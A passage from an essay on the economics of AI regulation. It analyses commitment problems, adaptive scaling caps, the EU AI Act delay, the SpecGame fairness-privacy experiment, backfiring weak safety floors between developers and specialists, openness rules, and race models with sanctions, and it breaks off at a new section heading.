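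Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule that is hard to change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel prize, traces the central bank reforms of the early 1990s to this research. The equivalent for AI would be a statute that is difficult to amend, or an agency that ministers can't easily overrule. But a rule that policymakers can't easily abandon when tempted is also hard to correct, and AI rules are likely to need more correction than monetary ones.

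A better solution would be a rule that changes with the evidence but gives the regulator no reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for such a rule in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they can't reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result.

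Zhang, Yue and Fang propose that the regulator cap how far the technology may scale in each period and adjust the cap as it learns more. The cap is set at the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm may go slower without paying anything, but it may not go faster. This works because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so if it chooses to slow down, it has probably learned something that would have made the regulator slow down too.

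Koh and Sanguanmoo then test whether the regulator would stick to such a rule. The regulator might abandon it if the firm could manipulate the next version by stopping or continuing at the right moment, if the regulator had since ruled out the dangers the rule guarded against, or if enforcement was no longer worthwhile once the technology had grown. They prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive cap is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would keep in all three cases. Roughly speaking, the cap at each date is what the regulator would choose on that date anyway, so the regulator does not need to commit to it in advance.

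How reassuring this is depends on two assumptions in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. The first is that the regulator cares only about the level of the technology and can keep the cap in force without using any resources. In the worked example, staying strict is a burden, which tempts the regulator to relax. Real agencies are more like the example in this respect, because enforcement uses up staff time and political support. The second assumption is that the regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled, so the earlier problem of not seeing what firms have built applies here too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

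The EU's delay of parts of its AI Act in 2026 is a real example of a relaxed rule. The duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the duties will begin on 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading this as a general pause, because the duties for general-purpose models and most transparency rules kept their original dates.

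The delay only partly fits the Kydland and Prescott problem, in which the government relaxes its policy because people have already acted on its promise. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's recitals give more mundane reasons: technical standards arrived late and national authorities were slow to set up. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the political language around the change stressed simplification and competitiveness, and argues that the EU bought itself time without fixing an over-demanding law. Both explanations may be true. Either way, a company that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance early, while a competitor that had bet on a delay did not.

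The new law sets fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of standards, which should help its credibility. Legal 500 notes this choice and advises companies not to count on a further extension. But high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that expects the new date to hold therefore has a reason to release before it, and the postponement has given the makers of hiring and credit systems sixteen more months to do so.

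## An experiment with face classifiers: regulator first or builder first

The worked examples so far use invented payoffs. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured payoffs on image classifiers they had trained. They ran the same regulatory game both with the regulators moving first and with the company moving first. They call it SpecGame, after the specification, a pair of limits on how unequally a model may treat different groups and how much it may reveal about the people in its training data.

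### The players and their losses

The model builder trains a program, such as one that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and wants it to be as accurate as possible. A fairness regulator limits how differently the program may treat groups such as races. A privacy regulator limits what the program may reveal about the people in its training photographs.

The privacy limit relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it. The builder adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be much the same without any one person's data. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), measures how much difference one person can make. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance for rare exceptions.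 At ε = 0 the model would reveal nothing about anybody, but it would also have learned nothing. A larger ε means less noise, usually higher accuracy, and weaker protection.

Each regulator's loss is the amount by which the model exceeds its limit, or zero if the model complies. The fine is proportional to the excess. The builder therefore minimises

model error + λ_fair × C_fair × (disparity above the limit) + λ_priv × C_priv × (ε above the limit).

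The regulators choose C_fair and C_priv, which set the fine per unit of violation. Each of the two λs is the amount of extra error the builder would accept to avoid a fine of one unit, and only the builder knows their values.

If the fine is too low, the builder treats it as a cost of doing business. Suppose that exceeding the privacy limit by one unit of ε cuts the error by 2 percentage points. If the fine hurts the builder as much as 1 point of error would, it pays the fine and keeps the less private model. If the fine hurts as much as 3 points, it complies. SpecGame's regulators examine every model, but in the data deletion game of Lin and colleagues, the operator discounts the penalty for failing an audit by the chance of being caught. With a one-in-three chance of detection, a fine equivalent to 3 points deters the builder only as much as a certain fine equivalent to 1 point. But a fine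 large enough to ruin a builder may keep it out of the market.

### How ParetoPlay works

To find where the game settles, Yaghini and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ParetoPlay. It uses the Pareto frontier, the set of models whose accuracy, fairness or privacy nobody can improve without worsening another of the three. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier of Fairness* (2023) had already traced such frontiers for two face datasets. Accuracy rose with ε, and looser fairness limits let the model answer more queries.

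When the regulators lead, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before play starts, it trains many models at different fairness and privacy settings, records how each performs, and gives every player the resulting frontier.
2. The regulators choose a specification, which becomes the starting point.
3. The builder moves both settings a short way in the direction that most reduces its own loss, including fines.
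4. Each regulator in turn chooses its penalty scale and moves its own setting a short way to reduce its own loss.
5. After each move, the player trains a real model at the new settings and adds the result to the shared record. This keeps errors in the estimated frontier from building up.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, with each move about two thirds the size of the one before.

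When the builder leads, it chooses the starting point instead. The first mover picks the point on the frontier that suits it best. Unlike the leader of a Stackelberg game, it does not anticipate how the others will respond.

Yaghini and colleagues prove that ParetoPlay reaches a correlated equilibrium, a broader category than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and in ParetoPlay that signal is the frontier. A builder gains nothing by submitting a model off the frontier, because the other players keep training their own models and would find a better one. The proof does not show that play will end at a point the regulators like, since a builder that pays its fines and carries on as before can also be in equilibrium.

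### The design

| Dataset | Task | Groups compared | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | FairPATE |
| FairFace | Gender | Race | FairPATE |
| CelebA | Smiling or not | Gender | FairPATE |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Digits 2 and 8 | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |

In FairPATE, "teacher" models (100 for UTKFace) vote on labels for public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. Disparity is the gap between one group and everyone else in how often the model predicts a given class. The student can decline a query if answering would break the fairness limit, so Yaghini and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of queries it answers.

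DPSGD-Global-Adapt adds noise while training a single model. Its fairness measure is whether privacy reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. To create such a gap, the experimenters reduced the digit 8 to about 1% of the data.

The researchers ran each experiment from five starting specifications and reported 95% confidence intervals. The intervals measure only how much the results vary across those specifications, not how much they would vary with other datasets or other kinds of builder.

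### What the order of play changed

Yaghini and colleagues first tested what happens when regulators announce limits but no fines, and found that moving first gave the regulators no lasting advantage. The regulators led in all four games, and the models met the limits at the start. The builders then adjusted the settings to make their models more useful, and by the end of every game they had violated either the fairness limit or the privacy limit. On MNIST, fairness ended up better than required because it was measured by how unevenly privacy protection reduces accuracy, so weakening privacy also reduced the unfairness.

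The comparison between the two orders did include fines, with both penalty scales set to 3, but it used only UTKFace and FairPATE. When the builder led, its models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than when the regulator led, and the share of queries they answered was 5 points higher. Disparity was also higher by 0.02, and ε by 4. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify their requirements first.

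The four-unit rise in ε loosens the privacy bound by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If ε goes from 1 to 5, for example, one person's data may change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, rather than 2.7. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that someone's photograph was in the training data. At ε = 1, studying the model can raise the attacker's confidence to 73% at most, leaving aside the allowance for rare exceptions. At ε = 5, the limit is above 99%. In practice, the model may leak far less than the guarantee allows.

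An earlier workshop version, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), reported that privacy ended up 3.76 times worse than required if regulators did not specify first. The 3.76 is a ratio to the requirement, while the later 4 is a difference between the two orders, so their similarity doesn't show that one result replicates the other.

In the inspection game at the start, both sides could prefer the same order. SpecGame can't produce that result, because ParetoPlay keeps play on the Pareto frontier, where one player's gain is always another's loss. The experiment therefore shows how the order of play divides the benefits, but not whether 5 points of accuracy are worth 4 units of ε.

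The size of the first-mover advantage probably also depends on how the moves shrink. After ten moves, a step is less than 2% of its original size, so the other players have little chance to undo a starting point they dislike. Yaghini and colleagues justify the shrinking by saying that players care more about the near term, but their settings suggest that it affected the result. With λ_priv at 0.01 and C_priv at 3, each unit of ε above the limit hurts the builder as much as 3 points of error. Four units above the limit would hurt it as much as 12 points, while it gained only about 5 by leading. A builder that could keep adjusting freely would have lowered ε again, unless much of the increase was within the limit. A regulator that can still make full-sized changes to its rules later may therefore lose less by going second than the simulation suggests.

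### Setting a fine without knowing how much it hurts

A regulator that doesn't know the λs can't predict whether a fine will change the builder's behaviour. Yaghini and colleagues propose that the regulator estimate the λs by training its own models. To estimate λ_priv, it compares pairs of models with the same disparity but different values of ε. Suppose that raising ε from 3 to 5 cuts the error from 12% to 10%, or one percentage point per unit of ε. With C_priv set to 1, the builder would be indifferent between the two models if λ_priv were 0.01, so the regulator takes 0.01 as the estimate from that pair. Averaging over many pairs from UTKFace and FairFace gave 0.01 for privacy and 0.3 for fairness.

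This procedure measures how much accuracy a violation gains, but not how much a fine hurts a particular company. A rich company may hardly notice a fine that would close a small one, and the regulator can't learn which kind it faces by training more models. The estimate is also an average, so a fine based on it will be too low at settings where breaking the limit brings an unusually large gain.

The suggested starting point for the penalty scale is 1/λ. That gives about 3.3 for fairness, close to the 3 that worked well in the simulations, but 100 for privacy, where 1.5 worked well. In practice, Yaghini and colleagues tried a range of values and looked for the point beyond which higher fines achieved little more. With C_fair at 3 and C_priv at 1.5, the disparity violations disappeared without any loss of accuracy, although lower fairness fines would have let the model answer up to 8% more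 queries. Very high privacy fines could weaken privacy instead, especially alongside low fairness fines, and raised ε by 0.25 on average.

If the first fine is too low, the regulator can raise it. In a simulation, the scales of both fines started at 1, and many of the games broke the disparity limit by 6%. Raising both to 3 ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger. A final increase to 4.5 resolved the one remaining privacy violation. It is unclear which fine was raised, because the main text describes an increase in C_priv while the table of settings has C_fair at 4.5. Yaghini and colleagues also leave open what a regulator can enforce if the fine is capped, as it often is by law.

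Raising the fine works only if the regulator can detect the violation. In another experiment, the regulators had FairFace and the builder had UTKFace. The difference in data usually mattered little. Violations followed similar paths on both datasets, and the builder's model was on average 2% more accurate than the regulators'. In one case, however, the game reached a privacy level at which disparity on FairFace could not exceed the limit. The regulators therefore saw no violation and imposed no fine, and the builder kept loosening its fairness setting until its model broke the limit on UTKFace.

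### Later work and larger models

SpecGame is an early result on small classifiers. The public record of *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) lists only one version, dated 5 February 2024. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) call SpecGame the closest work to their own, but criticise it for having only one builder and for needing many rounds and an estimated frontier. They add that helping companies optimise their strategies is not a regulator's job.

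In an alternative auction design, the regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and announces a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Companies decide how much to spend on compliance, knowing they can't recover the money, and submit their models. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum, pairs the rest at random, and rewards the more compliant model in each pair. The reward gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum, whereas in SpecGame a builder gains nothing by doing better than the limit. In experiments, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. The regulator always moves first in this design, so it does not retest the effect of who moves first.

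Parts of SpecGame would be hard to reproduce with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. ParetoPlay trains a new model after every move. This is practical with UTKFace, which has under 24,000 images, and a student model that needs only 30 passes through its training data, but no regulator could repeatedly train frontier models to trace the trade-off curve. The curve also depends on the task, and Yaghini and colleagues warn that recommendations based on guessing age from photographs may not suit guessing gender.

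The players can share a frontier only because their data come from the same source, photographs of faces labelled by gender. Bornstein and colleagues make a similar assumption about the data that companies and regulators use for testing. But people use a general-purpose model for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, and no single dataset represents them all. If two collections of face photographs can differ enough to hide a violation, the risk is presumably greater when the uses are this varied.

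The privacy limit has an unusual advantage because ε has a precise meaning and the builder can calculate it from how it trained the model. No equivalent figure exists for the chance that a model will help somebody break into a computer network. Tests can show that a model did something dangerous, but a model that passes them may still be capable of dangerous things. Even ε is very hard to measure from outside, because the failures it guards against are rare. SpecGame's regulators avoid this problem by training their own models. But providers of commercial systems usually keep their data, model weights and training procedures private, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out. A regulator may have to judge compliance from the model's responses alone, which is one reason for proposals to make licences depend on test evidence.

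## General-purpose AI in civil markets: when weak rules reduce safety

SpecGame has a single builder, which trains a model and is responsible for it. In most civil markets, at least two firms are involved. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular job, such as summarising doctors' notes. The regulator must therefore decide which firm to regulate as well as how strictly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models that decision. In its model, the regulator always moves first and the firms always obey, yet the product can still end up less safe than with no rule. PNAS published the work on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

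### The game with one specialist

The simplest version treats safety as the only thing that matters about the product. Play runs as follows.

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, for the specialist, or for both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level g, or walks away.
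4. The specialist raises the product to a final level f, or walks away.

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Otherwise revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done:

developer's earnings = δrf − c₀g²

specialist's earnings = (1 − δ)rf − c₁(f − g)².

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ equal 1, and for now the split stays at half each, whatever the rule. With no rule, the specialist gains 1/2 from each extra unit of safety, so it adds safety until the next unit would cost more than that, at 0.25. It adds the same amount however much safety the developer has already built in. The developer faces the same trade-off and builds to 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

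Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.45. The product is already at 0.5, but under this rule the developer can do nothing and still count on a level of 0.45. The specialist then has to do all the work, which costs it 0.2025 out of revenue of 0.225. That leaves it with 0.0225, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.225, more than before. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45 because the developer has withdrawn 0.25 of safety work and the specialist has added only 0.20.

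A developer that does nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. Any floor below that changes nothing, and a floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety as long as both firms stay in the market. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and the worst are just above 0.375, where safety drops by a quarter. The claim that weak regulation is worse than none is therefore too broad even within the model, since a very weak rule has no effect. A rule does harm when it is set a little below what firms already do. A cautious regulator might well set such a rule by writing down current good practice and leaving some margin.

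This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a leader does at least as well by committing. The theorem assumes that the leader picks its best commitment, and a regulator that had worked out the developer's response would never pick a floor of 0.45, because having no floor gives a safer product. Laufer and colleagues don't give their regulator an objective. They impose the floor and derive what follows. To stay out of the harmful range, a real regulator would have to know how safe the product would be without a rule and how the firms divide their revenue, and the revenue split is usually in a private contract.

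### How general the effect is, and what bargaining changes

Laufer and colleagues prove that every one-attribute game with these quadratic costs has a floor that reduces safety, provided the rule targets only the specialist and both firms get some of the revenue. Such a floor is always below the level of safety the firms would reach on their own. A given floor reduces safety exactly when the developer earns more by leaving the specialist to comply at the minimum than it would earn without a rule. Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work for costs that rise with the cube or a higher power of effort.

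The harmful range is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue, because it gains more from a product that somebody else has made safe. In the example, the floor must exceed 0.375 before a developer with half the revenue stops investing, and 0.45 before a developer with a fifth does.

I held the split fixed for simplicity, but in the full game the firms bargain after they learn the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes their combined earnings, the developer gets half when there is no rule. It gets nearly 88% when the specialist faces a floor of 0.49, the example Laufer and colleagues solve in their proof. At that split the specialist would reject the deal if it had to do all the work, so the developer builds to 0.245. Final safety is 0.49, the developer earns 0.37 and the specialist earns nothing. The product is only slightly less safe than without a rule, and the developer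 keeps up nearly all of its effort.

This kind of bargaining also shrinks the range of harmful floors, which now runs from about 0.44 to 0.5 instead of starting at 0.375. At a floor of 0.4, for example, the firms do best together by giving the developer about 40% of the revenue. That share is just low enough that the developer gains nothing from letting the specialist do the work, so safety stays at 0.5.

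If the firms instead aim for equal earnings under the 0.49 floor, the developer gets about a quarter of the revenue and invests nothing. Each firm then earns about 0.125, which is less than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues report that simulations show regulation backfiring under three other standard bargaining rules, including this one. The fall in safety therefore seems fairly robust, but the developer's profit from it is not, so I would be wary of using the fixed-split numbers to predict which firms will lobby for which rule.

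### Why a floor on both firms can help them

A floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist raises the product's safety to 1 and each firm's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.25 (0.5 − 0.25). The table compares this with other ways of placing the floors, again with an equal split.

| Floors | Developer builds to | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
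| Specialist 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that takes choices away from firms can raise their earnings. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so without the rule each does too little. If the two merged, the combined firm would choose exactly 0.5 and 1.

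The two firms can't reach those levels through promises alone. If the developer keeps its side by building to 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 by keeping the agreement and 0.3125 by adding only half of what it promised. The specialist will therefore break the agreement, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this and goes back to building to 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer to cooperate but each has a reason not to. If the regulator sets a floor for both firms, the specialist can no longer stop early, so the developer can safely invest. The floor commits the firms in the same way that a statutory inspection quota committed the regulator in the inspection game.

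In the model, the firms can't write a safety level into their contract because their agreement covers only the division of revenue. A court might struggle to tell whether the specialist had done the promised work, but a regulator would have the same difficulty. The case for a public rule therefore has to rest on powers that a contracting partner lacks, such as inspecting or blocking a sale, or on the difficulty of negotiating and policing a separate safety contract with each of a developer's customers.

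Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split in which both firms get something, both benefit if the developer's floor is slightly above its unregulated level and the specialist's floor is above its own by twice that amount. In the example, floors of 0.3 and 0.6 raise each firm's earnings to 0.21. Earnings peak at floors of 0.5 and 1, return to 0.1875 at 0.75 and 1.5, and reach zero at 1 and 2. Beyond that nobody builds the product, so advice to set strict rules needs to include an upper limit.

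Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some AI firms ask for regulation, but a less flattering explanation is also consistent with the table. With a fixed split, the developer would earn more from a strict floor on the specialist alone (0.414) than from the joint floor. The product would be just as safe, but the specialist would make no profit and would presumably leave the market at the first unexpected cost. So in this example, adding the second floor makes the specialist viable and raises total earnings, but doesn't improve safety.

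### Adding performance

In a fuller version of the model, each firm can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 of these games by computer, varying the two floors and the revenue split while keeping costs and revenue at 1. Rules again backfired when the floor was just below the unregulated safety level of 0.5 and applied mainly to the specialist. The rules that raised both firms' earnings placed roughly equal demands on the two firms. Total earnings were again highest with floors of 0.5 and 1.

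A specialist that earns money from performance can absorb a loss on safety work without leaving the market, which can make it easier for the developer to leave safety to others. With an equal split, the developer can skip safety work entirely when the specialist's floor is as high as 0.75, whereas in the safety-only game it has to start contributing once the floor exceeds 0.5. The product is no less safe than before at those higher floors, but the specialist pays for all of the safety.

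The results also depend on whether safety and performance conflict, which the model represents with a term that raises or lowers the cost of working on both at once. When the two conflict strongly, the firms divide the labour. If only the developer has a floor, it works on safety and leaves performance to the specialist. If only the specialist has one, the developer works on performance and the specialist brings safety up to the minimum. When safety and performance support each other and both firms have floors, both do more than the rule requires. Someone who thinks that safer models are also more useful should therefore worry less about firms treating the floor as a target.

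Another simulation has one developer and three specialists in different markets. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three markets and lowered total safety across all three. A floor on the developer alone raised safety a little in every market. With floors of 0.8 on the developer and 1.2 on the specialists, the least safe product became safer and the floors did not backfire in any market. I find this the most useful of the simulations because general-purpose AI normally has one model serving many markets, though the results come from a single set of invented preferences.

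### Where to place the rule

Much policy advice aims to place the duty on a single firm. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, recommends identifying the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends aiming rules at use cases and impact. The case for this is that a company selling software to hospitals knows far more about hospitals than the developer of the underlying model.

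Laufer argues that it is better to ask what each firm needs to contribute, and how a duty on one will change the behaviour of the others, than to search for a single best-placed actor. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* he imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may then relax their own controls because they know the restaurants will check. EU law already puts some duties on both AI suppliers and the firms they supply.

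The two positions overlap, since one can agree that the hospital software company is best placed to prevent a certain harm and still want a floor on the developer to stop it from withdrawing work it was already doing. The disagreement matters most when a regulator has the staff or political support to regulate only one layer. In the one-attribute example, a floor on the developer alone can't reduce safety while both firms stay in the market, because the specialist still adds its 0.25. But the developer leaves the market once its floor passes about 0.68, so this approach can't raise safety much above 0.93.

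### What the result depends on

A weak rule can backfire only if customers pay for safety. The developer does safety work it could later cut back only because that work raises its revenue. If buyers couldn't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, or didn't care, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so even a weak floor on the specialist would be an improvement. Backfiring is therefore a risk in markets that already work fairly well, and is no reason to delay regulation where safety is neglected.

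The model also treats safety as a single number to which both firms add, so the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out, at a cost. But Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East points out that a downstream company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If some safety work is possible only upstream, the developer can't leave it to the specialist. The specialist might then be unable to comply, which would give the developer a reason to keep investing. Or the specialist might pass the required tests while the inherited weakness remained, and the product would be less safe than its measured safety suggested. The model can't show which outcome is more likely.

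This analysis assumes perfect enforcement, but partial enforcement may be worse for safety than either full enforcement or none. Under the 0.45 floor, the specialist earns 0.0225 if it complies and 0.0625 if it secretly does only the 0.25 of work that suits it, so it has an incentive to cheat. The developer stops investing only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 62.5%. If everyone expects firms to ignore the rule, safety therefore stays at 0.5. If compliance is 70% likely, the developer withdraws and average safety falls to 0.39, which is lower than under full enforcement.

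The payoffs leave out people who neither buy nor sell the product. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 0.5 to these outsiders, for example by preventing fraud against them. The safety floors that maximize the firms' earnings plus the outsiders' benefit are then 0.75 and 1.5, and each firm earns 0.1875, the same as with no rule. If a unit of safety is worth more than 0.5 to outsiders, the best rule leaves the firms worse off than they would be with no rule. So the finding that regulation can please everyone applies mostly to harms that customers already pay to avoid. If an AI model might help somebody attack a power grid, the regulator should expect firms to oppose even the right rule.

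The model also keeps the floor fixed, whereas in politics a weak law may lead to a stronger one or let opponents argue that the problem has been dealt with. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* considers both possibilities and judges the evidence unclear. A rule that backfires in its first year could still be worthwhile if it led to a floor on both firms in its third. Finally, the model has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when several race.

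### Rules on openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, by Tori Qiu with Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), examines a different kind of rule, again with a developer and a specialist. Some laws, including the EU's, exempt "open-source" models from part of their requirements, so the regulator must decide how open a model has to be to qualify. In the paper, openness runs from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where it publishes every component and does not restrict its use. The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, which represents the cost of the duties that fall on models below the threshold. The developer starts with a model of performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it. The specialist then raises its performance to α₁.

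Opening the model makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve. But the developer gives up income from charging for access, and has to pay for documentation and safe release. In return it gains some reputation and saves on running the model for customers. The developer keeps the model closed if the penalty is below

θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁],

where δ is its share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain and c is the cost of running the model, the last two per unit of performance. When the specialist adds little, α₁ is close to α₀, and the penalty needed to change the developer's mind grows in proportion to the model's performance. A model five times as good needs a penalty five times as large.

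If the penalty for missing the openness threshold is too small relative to that threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. Both firms can end up poorer with no gain in openness. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Here too, a regulator that moves first makes things worse, though this rule wastes money rather than reducing the openness it was meant to promote.

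A well-chosen rule can help both firms when the model is weak. When Qiu and colleagues set initial performance at 0.1, the developer kept its model almost completely closed without a rule, and each firm earned a little under 0.05. A range of thresholds and penalties raised openness, final performance and both firms' earnings. A weak model brings in little income behind a paywall, so the developer loses little by opening it, while the specialist's improvements add a lot. At an initial performance of 1, a higher threshold still increased openness and the specialist's earnings, but reduced the developer's earnings.

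Some real-world evidence supports the basic trade-off. Qiu and colleagues show that better models tend to have more closed components, and that closed models have led open ones by several months. These findings are weak evidence for their particular equations, because almost any account in which firms charge for their best products would predict them.

A fixed penalty becomes less effective as models improve. A developer that would once have opened its model to avoid the penalty will eventually keep the model closed and treat the penalty as an ordinary business expense. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest scaling penalties to features such as a model's baseline performance. But their analysis is based on the assumption that openness is generally good, and they acknowledge that a regulator must also consider the safety risks of more capable models. A developer can't take back a model's weights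 after publishing them, so a penalty that rises with capability could put the most pressure on developers to release the models that are most dangerous to release.

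## Several developers in a race: sanctions and voluntary commitments

The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model has no rival. When several developers compete, time spent on safety can let the others get ahead, so a firm may skip tests it would have run without competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that delaying a release for extra testing can reduce a company's market share. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long term.

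### How the race works

Han and colleagues model two developers racing to dominate a field through AI. The race takes W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c each round for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is more than 1. Each round, the two share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a prize B, which they split if they tie. With probability p, an unsafe developer loses everything it has earned.

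In the main example, the prize is large and close. B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while b is 4 and c is 1. Because b and c are so small, they hardly affect the payoffs per round, which are roughly as follows in units of B/2W.

| Developer's own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1 is more than s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s.

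To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that meet in pairs. A developer tends to copy another that earns more, and occasionally tries a different behaviour at random. Safe behaviour is more likely to take over an unsafe population than unsafe behaviour is to take over a safe one if the entries in the safe row of the table add up to more than those in the unsafe row. This requires 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

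If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows one worked example from each of the three resulting regions.

| Risk, p | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Compliance zone: safety is better for both and spreads unaided |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Dilemma zone: safety is better for both, but unsafe development spreads |
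| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Innovation zone: fast development is better for both and spreads |

Han and colleagues conclude that the dilemma zone is the only one where a regulator should force developers to be safe. Developers are already safe in the compliance zone, and forcing them to be safe in the innovation zone would make them poorer.

More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone. With N teams, the lower boundary does not change, but the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. For five teams, the upper boundary is 0.94. At a 90% risk of losing everything, safety would prevail between two developers but not among five, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins the prize.

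### What the zones leave out

The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time worth 1.5 times as much. This measure suits developers who go straight from one race to the next. If the prize comes only once and waiting does not reduce its value, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but also risk losing it. The lower boundary then drops to zero and the innovation zone disappears.

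"Better for both" also refers only to the developers. At p = 0.2, fast development gives each of them 1.2 instead of 1, but that gain disappears if each disaster also costs the public more than a third of the prize. Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster hurts the rival developer too. The boundaries in a short race do not change, which is unsurprising because a safe developer facing an unsafe one was already earning almost nothing.

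Another assumption is that a safe developer never gets the prize after an unsafe rival's disaster. This may make the dilemma look worse than it is. If the safe developer could carry on and win, the upper boundary in the two-team example would fall from 0.78 to 0.54.

### Sanctions on every unsafe developer

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that work safely and punish any rival that doesn't. The punishment slows the rival from the next round onwards, and it also slows the punisher somewhat. In practice, it might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share research.

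Suppose the punishment lowers the unsafe developer's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the punisher's by 0.3, to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race. At p = 0.6 this solves the dilemma, because cutting corners no longer wins the prize. Punishment helps even if it slows both developers by 1. In a long enough race, the upper boundary then falls from 0.78 to about 0.6.

At p = 0.2 the same efficient punishment leaves developers worse off. The punisher still wins, so safe development spreads and everyone earns 1 instead of 1.2. The sanction applies to what a developer does regardless of how dangerous it is, so it is just as effective where developers would be better off without it. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know s and p in advance, which is hardest when a technology is new.

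Rewards for safe rivals don't have this side effect. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any outcompete those that give them, and in the innovation zone fast developers then outcompete these safe ones. But rewards are usually less effective than punishment in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

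### Sanctions tied to a pledge

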